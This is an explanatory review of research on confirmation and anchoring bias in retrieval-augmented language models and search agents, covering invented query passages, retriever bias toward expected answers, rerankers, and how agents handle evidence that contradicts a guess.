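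The researchers split each passage into sentences and discarded any that repeated the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the dataset's gold evidence entailed each remaining sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the evidence is. A claim counted as matched if at least one sentence passed. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims matched, depending on the model, method and dataset, so the hypothetical passages often contained the real evidence or its equivalent.

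GPT-4o-mini's recall on FEVER shows how much this mattered. Recall here is the percentage of the gold evidence that appeared in the top five results.

| Method | No invented passage, all claims | With passage, all claims | With passage, matched claims | With passage, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE, using Contriever | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| Query2doc, using BM25 | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |

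On unmatched claims, both methods scored below the plain retriever's overall average. The final verdicts followed the same pattern. With HyDE, they scored 57.8 on matched claims and 41.9 on unmatched ones, compared with 53.1 overall for plain Contriever. (These scores are macro F1, which averages accuracy across the types of verdict.)

The comparison doesn't establish that passages without the right evidence made the search worse, because the 26.8 is an average over all claims, and the unmatched claims may be harder for any retriever. A model is more likely to know the evidence for a claim about a famous subject, and such evidence may also be easier to find. The difference in difficulty would not have to be large. With HyDE, 83.5% of the claims matched. If plain Contriever scored 27.5 on those claims and 23.4 on the rest, it would still average 26.8, and HyDE would have done no harm to the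 unmatched claims. A fair test would compare the two methods on the same unmatched claims.

HyDE's results also vary more across the other models. Its recall on FEVER's unmatched claims was above 26.8 for four of the seven models, while Query2doc's was below BM25's 31.0 for all seven. This could be because a wrong name or year does more damage in a keyword query, where it counts as a separate word, than in a vector that blends it with the rest of the passage. But the Query2doc comparison has the same problem with difficulty.

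The matched group doesn't contain only correct guesses either. Suppose the gold evidence is "The Alder Bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1934." A passage that describes the bridge as a steel arch in one sentence and gives its opening year as 1933 in another would count as matched, because the evidence entails the first sentence. This is a serious limitation for wrong-relation errors, since a model that makes one usually has the right subject and can produce other true claims about it.

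Yoon and colleagues make no causal claim about leaked training data, and they caution that their findings may not apply to factual question answering. Still, their results give good reason to doubt that an invented passage helps as much when the model doesn't know the subject. One alternative is to take the extra information from real documents. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) builds on HyDE this way, using a language model's relevance feedback to avoid the problems with invented documents.

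### What models add without being told to guess

A model can put knowledge into a query even when it is told only to write one. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, examined 77,004 queries that eight language models wrote while simulating people starting a search. The queries covered 100 topics, each with a backstory describing what someone wanted to know. Crowd workers had already written queries from the same backstories.

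In one backstory, a friend is worried about their health after visiting the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Someone who knew only the backstory would probably not learn those terms until they read the search results.

Ma and colleagues call such terms candidate answer-side concepts. To receive the label, a concept had to meet five conditions:

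- None of the crowd workers had used it for that topic.
- The backstory did not support it.
- It was among the 200 most distinctive terms in the topic's relevant documents and appeared in at least two of them.
- It was neither a stopword or standard search term nor very common in the document collection.
- It was not an everyday English word.

By this definition, 7.40% of the non-generic concepts in the queries were answer-side, and these concepts appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The 7.40% figure includes two control conditions in which the researchers showed the models text or terms from relevant documents. In the three conditions where the models saw only the backstory, the rate was between 5.60% and 6.84%.

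The label is approximate. Three people reviewed 220 labelled concepts and judged that 45.5% would have required research. Counting concepts that a searcher might know from personal experience as correct raises the label's precision to 68.2%. Most of the rest were common knowledge or had support in the backstory that the automatic check missed.

A guessed year could receive this label. If a model searched for "Alder Bridge 1933" and no person had included that year, the label would probably apply, because accurate pages about the bridge mention 1933. A guess of 1920 would probably not receive it, because the relevant documents would be unlikely to mention that year. The method therefore labels correct answers and near misses, without distinguishing between them, but not wild guesses.

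On average, the extra concepts helped the search. When Ma and colleagues deleted them from 14,755 queries, nDCG@10 fell by 6.6 points, more than when they deleted the same number of other content words. A drop was expected because every labelled concept was prominent in relevant documents. But adding such a concept to 289 queries that had none lowered the score slightly. Across the whole set, the rate of answer-side concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in retrieval scores, after accounting for the prompt and query length. The study shows that models put unrequested knowledge into queries, but it does not estimate the harm when that knowledge is wrong.

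Telling the models to avoid unsupported concepts cut the share of queries with at least one answer-side concept from 33.5% to 20.7%, while telling them to write as domain experts raised it to 41.5%. Filtering worked much better. Ma and colleagues generated hundreds of queries per topic and picked the one with the fewest answer-side concepts. For 99 of the 100 topics, that query had none, and even five candidates per topic were enough for 95% of topics. Picking queries only this way lowered nDCG@10 from 17.6 to 15.7, but requiring vocabulary that people commonly used as well brought it back to 17.4.

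This filter needs a set of human queries and a list of relevant documents, and a live search agent has neither. Using a language model as the filter instead may not work well. When six models repeated the human reviewers' task, they classed between 16% and 32% of the concepts that needed research as common knowledge. They seemed to treat information as common knowledge because it was available to them, so a model checking its own query could easily miss what it had added.

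Like simulated users, search agents sometimes look for support for a name they already have in mind. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave models 822 synthetic interview transcripts, based on real people but without their names, and asked the models to identify the speakers. Some models proposed a name before retrieving anything and then used search to corroborate it, while others found the name in the results. Xiao and Yu point out that a user's hypothesis can also guide the search.

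A query can also favour what a model remembers by omitting a relevant detail. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that search agents working on legal questions rarely included the relevant date in their queries, although the date determines which version of a law applies. For a 2010 case about probation in China, the 2009 and 2023 versions of Article 74 of the Criminal Law lead to opposite conclusions. When asked to recite statutes, models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data. A query without a date does nothing to steer the search away from the version a model remembers best. Fan and colleagues don't show that the agents omitted dates because they remembered a particular version, and the agents may simply have written careless queries.

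### How much a matching page should count

A guess in the query also changes what the results are worth as evidence. Suppose a model gives 1933 a probability of 0.6 before it searches for "Alder Bridge 1933", and the search returns a page that mentions both the bridge and the year. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

If 1933 is the right answer, assume the search returns such a page with probability 0.95. If 1933 is wrong, the probability is still 0.80, because the builders completed the bridge that year and many accurate pages say so. Bayes' rule gives the probability that 1933 is right, given the page:

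(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.57 / 0.89 ≈ 0.64

Finding a page that mentions 1933 should make the model only slightly more confident in that answer. It searched for that year, so it would probably have found such a page even if 1933 were wrong.

Now suppose the model searches for "Alder Bridge opening year" instead, and the search returns a page stating that the bridge opened in 1933. Assume this happens with probability 0.70 if 1933 is right and 0.05 if it is wrong, since few pages would state the wrong opening year outright. Then the probability that 1933 is right is

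(0.6 × 0.70) / (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.42 / 0.44 ≈ 0.95

A model that treats the page from its "1933" search as this second kind of evidence will be 95% confident when it should be 64% confident. Over many such questions, about 36% of its answers would be wrong, rather than the roughly 5% implied by its confidence.

Finding more pages of the same kind raises the probability of 1933 only slowly. Each independent page multiplies the odds in favour of 1933 by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the model would need 15 of them to reach 95%. Fifteen results from one search are far from independent, because they all matched the same query and websites often copy from one another.

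The content of the page matters more than the wording of the query. A model that searches for "Alder Bridge 1933", opens the page and reads that the bridge opened in 1934 has found the answer even though its query contained the wrong year. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest when the model reads only a short excerpt, or stops as soon as it sees the year it expected.

But the query's wording still matters when a page explicitly states the opening year. A few careless websites may say that the bridge opened in 1933 even if it didn't, and a query containing 1933 is more likely to bring them up. Suppose that including the year raises the chance of finding such a statement from 0.70 to 0.90 if 1933 is right, and from 0.05 to 0.30 if it is wrong. Finding the same statement would then justify a confidence of 0.82 in 1933 instead of 0.95. Leaving the year out removes this source of bias, although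 the retriever may still favour the expected answer for other reasons.

### When it makes sense to test the favoured answer

Psychologists have studied the same habit in people. In an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960, participants learned that 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule, and they proposed other sets of three numbers to work it out. Someone who suspected "increasing by 2" would typically try sets such as 6, 8, 10. The experimenter said yes every time, because the real rule was any three increasing numbers. Only a set the participant expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7, could have exposed the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) builds on this experiment to study how language models select evidence, as distinct from how they interpret it.

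Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that it is often sensible for people to test cases where their hypothesis predicts a yes. They called this the positive test strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the participant's rule is narrower than the real one, but in many everyday situations it is the best way to find out that you are wrong.

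The argument for checking the cases your hypothesis picks out assumes that what you are looking for is rare and that the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tumours are malignant and a doctor's rule flags 100 as malignant. If 30 of the flagged tumours turn out to be benign, then 30 malignant ones must be among the 900 that the rule did not flag. The doctor therefore learns more about the rule's errors by checking flagged tumours, where 30% of checks reveal a mistake, than by checking unflagged ones, where about 3% do.

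Klayman and Ha analysed rules that sort many cases, so their result doesn't transfer directly to a question with one correct year, but their general point still applies. A model that gives 1933 a probability of 0.6, out of dozens of possible years, has good reason to look into 1933 before 1921. Starting with the favoured answer is reasonable as long as the search results would be different if that answer were wrong.

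Klayman and Ha illustrate this requirement with studies of how people judge personality. Participants who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts answer that question similarly, so participants were mistaken to treat the answer as informative. "Are you shy?" would have been a better question. A search for "Alder Bridge 1933" has the same defect as the party question because it returns much the same pages whether the bridge opened that year or workers only finished building it then.

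Klayman and Ha also suggest a way to measure how useful a test is before running it. They calculate the expected change in belief, which is the average amount by which the result will move your confidence, in either direction. For a test with two possible results, this is

expected change = 2 · p · (1 − p) · (a − b)

where p is the current probability that the hypothesis is right, a is the chance of a positive result if it is right, and b is the chance of a positive result if it is wrong (with a larger than b). For the two searches in the bridge example, p is 0.6:

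| Search | a | b | Confidence in 1933 if the page appears | Confidence if it doesn't | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alder Bridge 1933" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| "Alder Bridge opening year" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The neutral search is more than four times as informative as the search that names 1933. The latter is most informative when it finds no page connecting the bridge with 1933. Confidence should then drop from 0.60 to 0.27, but under these assumptions that happens only 11% of the time.

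A query that includes the model's guess can still be a good test of it. A search for "Alder Bridge opening ceremony 1933" should return reports from that year if the bridge opened then, and few or none if it opened in 1934. Similarly, if the model guesses who is speaking in an interview and searches for that name, a page about the wrong person will usually contradict something in the interview, such as the speaker's job or home town, which gives the model a chance to discover its mistake.

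Wen and Li's results suggest that models can gain confidence from such searches without becoming overconfident. Kimi K3 marked 21.1% of its proposed names as high-confidence with search and 6.5% without it. More than 93% of its high-confidence names were correct without search, and its accuracy on them with search was within 2.8 percentage points of that figure. These numbers combine names the model guessed first with names it found in the results, so they don't show how well it judged its own guesses.

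A neutral query can also test several plausible answers at once. Klayman and Ha point out that when the possible hypotheses are limited, the most efficient test is one that can rule out many of them together. A search for the bridge's opening year can return evidence for 1933, 1934 or any other year, while a search for "Alder Bridge 1933" mostly returns information about 1933.

A model that searches for particular years can at least search for the alternatives too. In a later version of Wason's task, the experimenters named both categories, calling increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED". Participants were much more successful, though they proposed even fewer sets that they expected to fail. They treated DAX and MED as separate rules and looked for examples of each. A model that searched for both "Alder Bridge 1933" and "Alder Bridge 1934" would probably find pages for both years, and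 would then have to read what happened in each.

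## Can the retriever itself favour the expected answer?

A retriever can favour the expected answer even when the query leaves it out. The query "Alder Bridge opening year" contains no year, but the language model behind a dense retriever may associate the bridge with 1933. The query's vector can then lie closer to those of pages that contain 1933. Avigad and colleagues call this search-by-answer bias.

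The bias can help if the expected answer is right, but that is when the user needs retrieval least. It is more of a problem when the facts have changed since the language model was trained. For example, a retriever searching for the most popular programming language might rank pages about the previous leader above pages about the current one.

### Two controlled contrasts

Avigad and colleagues started from a collection of simple facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. They turned each fact into a question and a few one-sentence passages. For example, one question is about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, and the recorded answer is India. The researchers drew Bulgaria as an alternative, which answers the same kind of question about somebody else.

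In the first test, called object-contrast, the two passages differ only in the answer:

- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India."
- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria."

Both sentences are about Roy's citizenship. If the retriever ignored which country they named, each type of sentence would win about half the time.

The second test, called relation-object conflict, pits the right relation against the familiar answer:

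- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria."
- "Mukul Roy died in India."

Only the first sentence addresses the question, so a retriever that followed the requested relation would always rank it higher.

The researchers also needed to know how strongly each retriever's language model expected the familiar answer. They gave it an unfinished sentence, such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two countries:

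x = log p(familiar answer) − log p(alternative answer)

If India had a probability of 0.6 and Bulgaria 0.003, x would be log 200, or about 5.3. If the two were equally likely, x would be zero. No documents are involved in this step. The researchers then compared x with the difference in retrieval scores:

y = s(question, passage with familiar answer) − s(question, passage with alternative answer)

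Here s is the retriever's score, rescaled to make differences comparable. In the conflict test, the passage with the familiar answer also has the wrong relation. If the retriever searches by answer, y should tend to rise with x.

This happened with all eight retrievers, each tested on 1,000 examples. In the table, "familiar answer first" and "wrong relation first" show the share of pairs in which the named passage scored higher.

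| Retriever | Object-contrast: correlation of x and y | Familiar answer first (%) | Conflict: correlation of x and y | Wrong relation first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5 | 0.19 | 36.6 |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9 | 0.22 | 40.6 |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0 | 0.30 | 42.5 |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5 | 0.26 | 39.8 |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3 | 0.13 | 38.2 |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5 | 0.30 | 56.5 |
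| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9 | 0.28 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6 | 0.29 | 65.0 |

The correlations are modest. A straight-line relationship with x accounts for between 4% and 27% of the variation in y in the first test, and between 2% and 9% in the second (the squares of the correlations). Other factors account for most of the score in the conflict test.

The high rates in the last column also have more than one cause. A retriever that was poor at telling "died in" from "has citizenship in" would often rank the wrong relation first, whatever country the sentence named. Adding "Mukul Roy died in Bulgaria" as a third passage would help separate this cause from search-by-answer bias, because it has the wrong relation without the familiar answer. The better evidence for the bias is that the error became more common as the model's expectation grew stronger. Qwen3-Embedding-8B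 ranked the wrong relation first in 55% of pairs in the lower-x half of the examples and 75% in the higher-x half.

The bias seems to come from the language model's original training rather than its later training as a retriever. When Avigad and colleagues recalculated x using the model from before its retriever training, the correlations remained positive for every retriever in both tests.

### How the completion page gets ahead

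For the bridge question, the competing passages might be "The Alder Bridge opened in 1934" and "Builders completed the Alder Bridge in 1933." Suppose a retriever's score is a simple sum. In this invented example, each passage gets 0.70 for naming the bridge. The first gets another 0.06 for being about its opening, while the second gets 0.03 because completing a bridge is closely related to opening it. If the retriever's model associates the bridge's opening with 1933, that year might add 0.04 to the second passage's score. The second passage then ranks first, with 0.77 against 0.76.

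A passage about an artist who painted the bridge in 1933 would get the same 0.04 for the year but nothing for its relation, so it would score only 0.74. A small bias towards the expected answer can reverse the ranking only when the two relations are close.

Swapping the top two results does little harm if the answering model reads 20 passages. Ranking matters more if an agent opens only the first result, or if dozens of pages that give the completion date push the opening report out of a short list of results.

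Results for individual relations depend heavily on the retriever. Birth and death are probably the study's closest match to completion and opening, since they are distinct events in one subject's history. On questions about where someone was born, the competing sentence might give the familiar place as where the person died or used to work. It ranked higher in 3.6% of pairs with Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 41.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 64.4% with Spider. A result for one retriever is therefore a poor guide to others, even a larger model from the same family.

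Some of the highest rates overstate the problem. For questions about where something is located, one of the "wrong" relations was the location of its headquarters, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked that relation first in 93.6% of these pairs. But a sentence that places an organisation's headquarters in a city is good evidence of where the organisation is, and a person might pick it too.

### What the contrasts leave out

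Every passage in these tests was a single sentence made from a template. Real pages are longer and often contain several dates and relations, so a page about the Alder Bridge might give both 1933 and 1934. Avigad and colleagues also kept only answers that the language model represents as a single token, to avoid comparing long answers with short ones, which rules out full dates such as 4 May 1934. None of the relations in the conflict test has a date as its answer, so applying the result to the bridge is an extrapolation.

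The way the examples were selected is a more serious problem for studying anchoring. The researchers kept only examples with x above zero, where the retriever's model already favoured the recorded answer over the alternative. The preference rates therefore describe this selected set, and would probably be lower across all factual questions. Depending on the retriever, the condition excluded between 16% and 41% of the available examples, in which the model rated the alternative at least as likely as the recorded answer. Those examples would be the most useful for testing whether a mistaken expectation leads the retriever to the wrong passage. The tests show a preference for answers that were familiar and recorded as correct in the dataset. A wrong expectation would presumably have the same effect, because the retriever has no separate check on whether its language model is correct.

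A language model may favour India because it knows who Mukul Roy is, or because the name looks Indian. Either would raise x, and either could bring the question's vector closer to sentences about India. The difference matters little for the ranking, but if the cause is only a loose association between a name and a country, it is an overstatement to say that the retriever has "answered" the question.

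### Questions with several right answers

In a second experiment, Avigad and colleagues used passages from a natural collection instead of templates. The questions came from QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers. For each retriever, they picked one correct answer that the retriever's language model ranked among its five most likely, and compared it with other correct answers that the model ranked below its top 20. They then checked where evidence for each answer appeared among the first 100 results.

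Every retriever tended to rank evidence for the familiar answer above evidence for the others. All the answers compared were correct, so differences in correctness cannot explain the ranking. A user who wants a complete list will see the obvious answers first and may never see others.

The experiment keeps the question the same but doesn't control for how much people have written about each answer. Famous answers usually have more pages, and those pages may explain the relation more clearly. Language models are also more likely to know famous answers, so some of the difference could come from the collection. The template experiment doesn't have this problem, because each answer gets one sentence, and the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

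### Rare subjects

If dense retrievers rely on facts their language models learned in training, they should perform poorly on subjects about which those models learned little. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found a large weakness of this kind in DPR, the dense retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues. They wrote questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" for 24 relations and counted how often the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer. DPR succeeded on 49.7% of the questions and BM25 on 72.0%. On questions about birthplaces, the figures were 25.4% and 75.3%.

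DPR did well on the most common subjects but quickly got worse as subjects became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common a subject was. This would be expected if a dense retriever finds the right page more easily for subjects it saw often in training, but it doesn't show that DPR favoured pages containing the expected answer. DPR may just have given rare names embeddings that were too similar to tell apart.

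A further experiment supports that second explanation. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on birthplace questions about other people. The training and test facts had no words in common, so DPR could not have learned the test answers from this training. Its success rate on birthplaces still rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Updating only the part that converts passages into vectors raised it to 72.8%, while updating only the part that converts questions raised it to 45.4%. Passages that answered birthplace questions were bunched together in vector space before the training and more spread out afterwards.

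A retriever can compare vectors without having this weakness. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes a dense retriever that combines DPR with a second model trained to imitate keyword search. On the same questions, with the results averaged slightly differently, its top 20 passages contained an answer 73.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for DPR and 70.8% for BM25.

Language models are less accurate about facts that appear in few of their training documents, and retrieval is the usual remedy. But *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that retrievers also have systematic trouble with rare subjects, so adding retrieval doesn't close the gap by itself. The retriever may fail to find the relevant page for the questions where the answering model's guess is least reliable.

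### When surface features matter more

The object-contrast test compares sentences that are identical except for the answer, so even a slight bias in the retriever can produce high preference rates. Real pages differ in many other ways. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested some of these differences by rearranging sentences from existing documents. Dense retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, repeated the subject's name, matched the query's exact spelling or put the relevant sentence first.

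When the researchers combined several of these features, even the best retrievers picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's title and said that it had received mixed reviews, while the other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. The documents were artificial and deliberately hard, but language models that received the misleading ones performed 34% worse than they did with no documents.

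Contriever can favour one answer over another without reliably favouring passages that contain an answer. In Avigad and colleagues' test, it ranked the familiar answer above the alternative in 72.3% of pairs. But Fayyaz and colleagues found that, on average, it scored a sentence containing the answer lower than one that only named the subject.

This makes search-by-answer bias hard to diagnose from a single bad ranking. A short web page that begins "The Alder Bridge, completed in 1933" could outrank a long newspaper report of the opening because it is brief and names the bridge at once, even if the retriever's model favoured no particular year. Testing for the bias would require changing 1933 to another year on the same page and checking whether the page's score fell.

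*Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) reports that simple query rewriting by a language model cut retriever bias by 54% overall, but failed when several biases acted together. Searching with an invented passage, as HyDE does, also made scores depend less on the features that cause bias. But for questions like the bridge one, the invented passage may put 1933 into the search.

### Can a reranker correct the order?

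Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's best results before the answering model sees them. The usual type is a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a passage together instead of comparing two vectors made separately. In principle, it can detect that "completed" doesn't answer a question about "opened". But cross-encoders are also language models with knowledge from training, so they could favour the expected answer too. Avigad and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied only dense retrievers.

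Reranking may not solve the problem automatically. *DeepEra* (2026) finds that, in scientific question answering, passages that closely resemble the question but don't logically answer it mislead systems that retrieve by comparing vectors. A page about the bridge's completion would be such a passage. The paper proposes a reranker that reasons about each passage.

Most of the available evidence on confirmation bias in reranking, where the reranker favours passages that agree with an existing belief, concerns beliefs stated in the query. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested rerankers on biased queries. A standard cross-encoder needed its top ten passages to include as much of the correct evidence as the paper's own reranker included in its top five. On some queries, though, the main question was clear enough for the cross-encoder to rank the correct evidence first despite the bias.

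Leading questions may cause similar trouble in medicine. According to *Retrieving evidence not reassurance*, a Monash University description of a student research project, recent work shows that RAG systems can systematically retrieve evidence that agrees with a query's framing and miss evidence against it. The description attributes this to the system as a whole, so the reranker's share is unknown. It also cites a manuscript by Wan, Venditti and colleagues on confirmation bias in checking scientific claims. The plan is to compare neutral and leading versions of the same health questions, and to try a reranker that balances supporting and refuting passages.

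A reranker could also acquire a bias from the way its developers train it. *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking* (2025) trains one to suit a particular answering model. The method estimates the model's confidence from its activations, first with the question alone and then with a passage added. If the passage lowers the confidence, it counts as a negative example:

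confidence(question + passage) < confidence(question)

This is sensible when the passage is confusing or irrelevant. But suppose the answering model is 90% sure that the bridge opened in 1933. A page that correctly says 1934 might make the model less sure which year is right, lowering its confidence to 60%. Under this rule alone, the correct page would count as bad, and a page that repeated 1933 could count as good. The correct page would count as good only if it made the model at least as sure of 1934 as it had been of 1933.

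## What happens when the evidence contradicts the guess?

Suppose a model guesses that the Alder Bridge opened in 1933, then retrieves a page that gives the year as 1934. In experiments from 2026, most models in this position gave the answer on the page. Some kept a wrong answer even with the right passage in their input, but agents often failed earlier, by not finding or not opening the page.

When a document contradicts a model's memory, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) separates this from two related problems: documents that contradict one another, and inconsistent memory, which leads a model to answer differently when someone rewords the question. A single search can involve all three.

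### Earlier research on memory and documents

Early experiments made models look stubborn. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and swapped the answer in the passage for another one. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers summarised such results with a memorisation ratio:

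M = original / (original + substitute)

When passages were altered to give a new answer, a model trained on questions that people had typed into Google still gave the original answer for up to 20% of them. A model trained on news questions did so for up to 75%. Larger models gave the original answer more often relative to the new one.

Swapping a single name in a passage can make it unconvincing. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. When ChatGPT instead wrote a complete, coherent passage contradicting the remembered answer, the tested models were much more likely to accept it. But when they were also given a passage supporting the remembered answer, they tended to keep that answer, even though a model had written the supporting passage from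 memory and it contained no independent evidence.

Including the guess in a search query can skew the results toward it. For example, a search for "Alder Bridge 1933" can return several pages that seem to support 1933 and only one that gives the date as 1934.

Recent models can also rely too heavily on the documents they are given. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five models multiple-choice questions that every model could reliably answer from memory, and gave them realistic documents that argued for a wrong answer. On all but one of the test sets, the models gave the document's answer most of the time. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the answer a user would read.

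In all these studies, the researchers put the documents straight into the model's input, whereas a search agent first has to find the conflicting page and open it.

### A hypothesis planted before the search

Xiao and Yu tested those earlier steps in small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of a sentence or two. They gave ten models a tool to search a world and a tool to open a full document. Each search returned the titles and nine-word excerpts of up to three documents.

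In one set of trials, an agent was allowed eight tool calls to find out who wrote a fictional work, the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents that read as firsthand records from the time named the correct author, while three later records named someone else. In some runs, the user only asked the question. In others, the user also proposed the wrong author, admitted to being unsure, and asked the agent to check.

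A program wrote every document, so the researchers knew which author each one supported. This let them record whether the search results included any document that contradicted the user's hypothesis, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent's final answer was. The table shows the drop in each measure, in percentage points, when the user proposed the wrong author. Negative numbers are increases.

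| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in runs where an opposing document appeared | Fall in runs where the agent opened one | Main place of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Never surfaced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Never surfaced |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Surfaced but unopened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Opened and overridden |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Opened and overridden |
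| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Opened and overridden |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No loss detected |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison. For the three models with no detected loss, the confidence intervals make a loss of even 2 points unlikely.

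The two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol, went wrong when writing the search query. The wrong author's name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries when the user proposed nobody and in 79% when the user proposed that author, as in the "Alder Bridge 1933" search. The search then returned an opposing document in only 20.5% of runs, down from 76%. Because the search tool matched keywords, the results can't show whether the agent was looking for support or had just copied the user's words. When the agents did open an opposing document, they rarely sided with the user: Luna did so in 12% of 41 runs and Sol in none of 66.

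Qwen3-Next usually had an opposing document in its results but did not open it. It opened one in 58% of runs without a hypothesis and in 25.5% of runs with a wrong hypothesis.

The other three models with losses usually opened the opposing evidence when it appeared. In runs where GLM-5 opened it, the model gave the user's wrong candidate 25% of the time, compared with 1% when the user had proposed nobody. For MiniMax M2.5 the figures were 45% and 23%, so the hypothesis worsened a problem the model already had. These comparisons are rough because the hypothesis can change which runs include an opened document. Xiao and Yu used "opened and overridden" as a catch-all label for any model that lost accuracy without a fall of at least 20 points at either earlier step.

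An instruction to look for opposing evidence even led MiniMax M2.5 to open more of it and answer less accurately.

### A user's hypothesis and the model's own

All of these losses followed a suggestion from a user, so they may reflect deference to the user. Xiao and Yu also ran trials in which the user proposed the correct author. Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and it rose most for Luna, the model that a wrong suggestion had hurt most. Deference explains that pattern at least as well as confirmation bias.

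The researchers then asked the agents to state a hypothesis of their own in one sentence before searching. The effects were smaller and less consistent. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, depending on the model, and only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain passed the study's significance test.

This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a first-pass answer, and it found no detectable harm. But the test is weak because an agent has no reason to favour one name before it searches, since nobody can remember who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. An agent that associates the Alder Bridge with 1933 from its training might hold on to its guess more firmly.

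*Failing to Falsify* gives better evidence that models favour their own hypotheses when they choose what to test. It adapts Wason's number task. In each of up to 45 rounds, a model states its guess at the hidden rule and tests three more numbers. A test is compatible if it fits the model's current guess and incompatible otherwise.

All eleven model configurations proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Extended reasoning helped without making models test their guesses more severely. With it, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

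The hidden rules were generally broad, and Klayman and Ha showed that testing cases that fit the guess works badly when the rule is broad. The guesses also came from numbers in the puzzle instead of from memory. The experiment therefore shows a habit that could keep a search agent on the wrong track, but not that the agent would ignore a page that plainly contradicts its guess.

### Result order and dead ends

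A model that resists a user's suggestion can still be swayed by the order of its search results. Xiao and Yu's result-order trials swapped the documents for the right and wrong candidates on the first results page. The agent had only three tool calls in these trials.

Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong candidate more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 points for MiniMax M2.5. For the tenth model, Fable 5, missing responses made it unclear whether the rate rose or fell. Claude Opus 5, which had lost no accuracy when a user suggested a wrong hypothesis, adopted the wrong candidate 26.0 points more often. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of trials.

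When the researchers instead gave the agents all the relevant documents in full, with no search, order had a detectable effect (7.5 points) only on Qwen3-Next. These agents had more evidence and didn't need tool calls to read it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

These trials did not involve a prior guess, but a guess can lead to the same order of results. If the query contains 1933, or the retriever's underlying model associates that year with the bridge, the completion page may rank first. The effect of result order would then add to any influence the guess already had.

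An agent's earlier searches on a question can also keep it from changing direction. Xiao and Yu wrote a history of ten fruitless searches into the agent's input and told it to continue. In comparison runs, they used an equally long history of searches on neutral topics. They counted how often the agent switched strategy, meaning that at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

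The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. For seven of them, the reduction was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-Next it was 63.5 points, from 87% of runs after the neutral history to 23.5% after the dead end. MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect.

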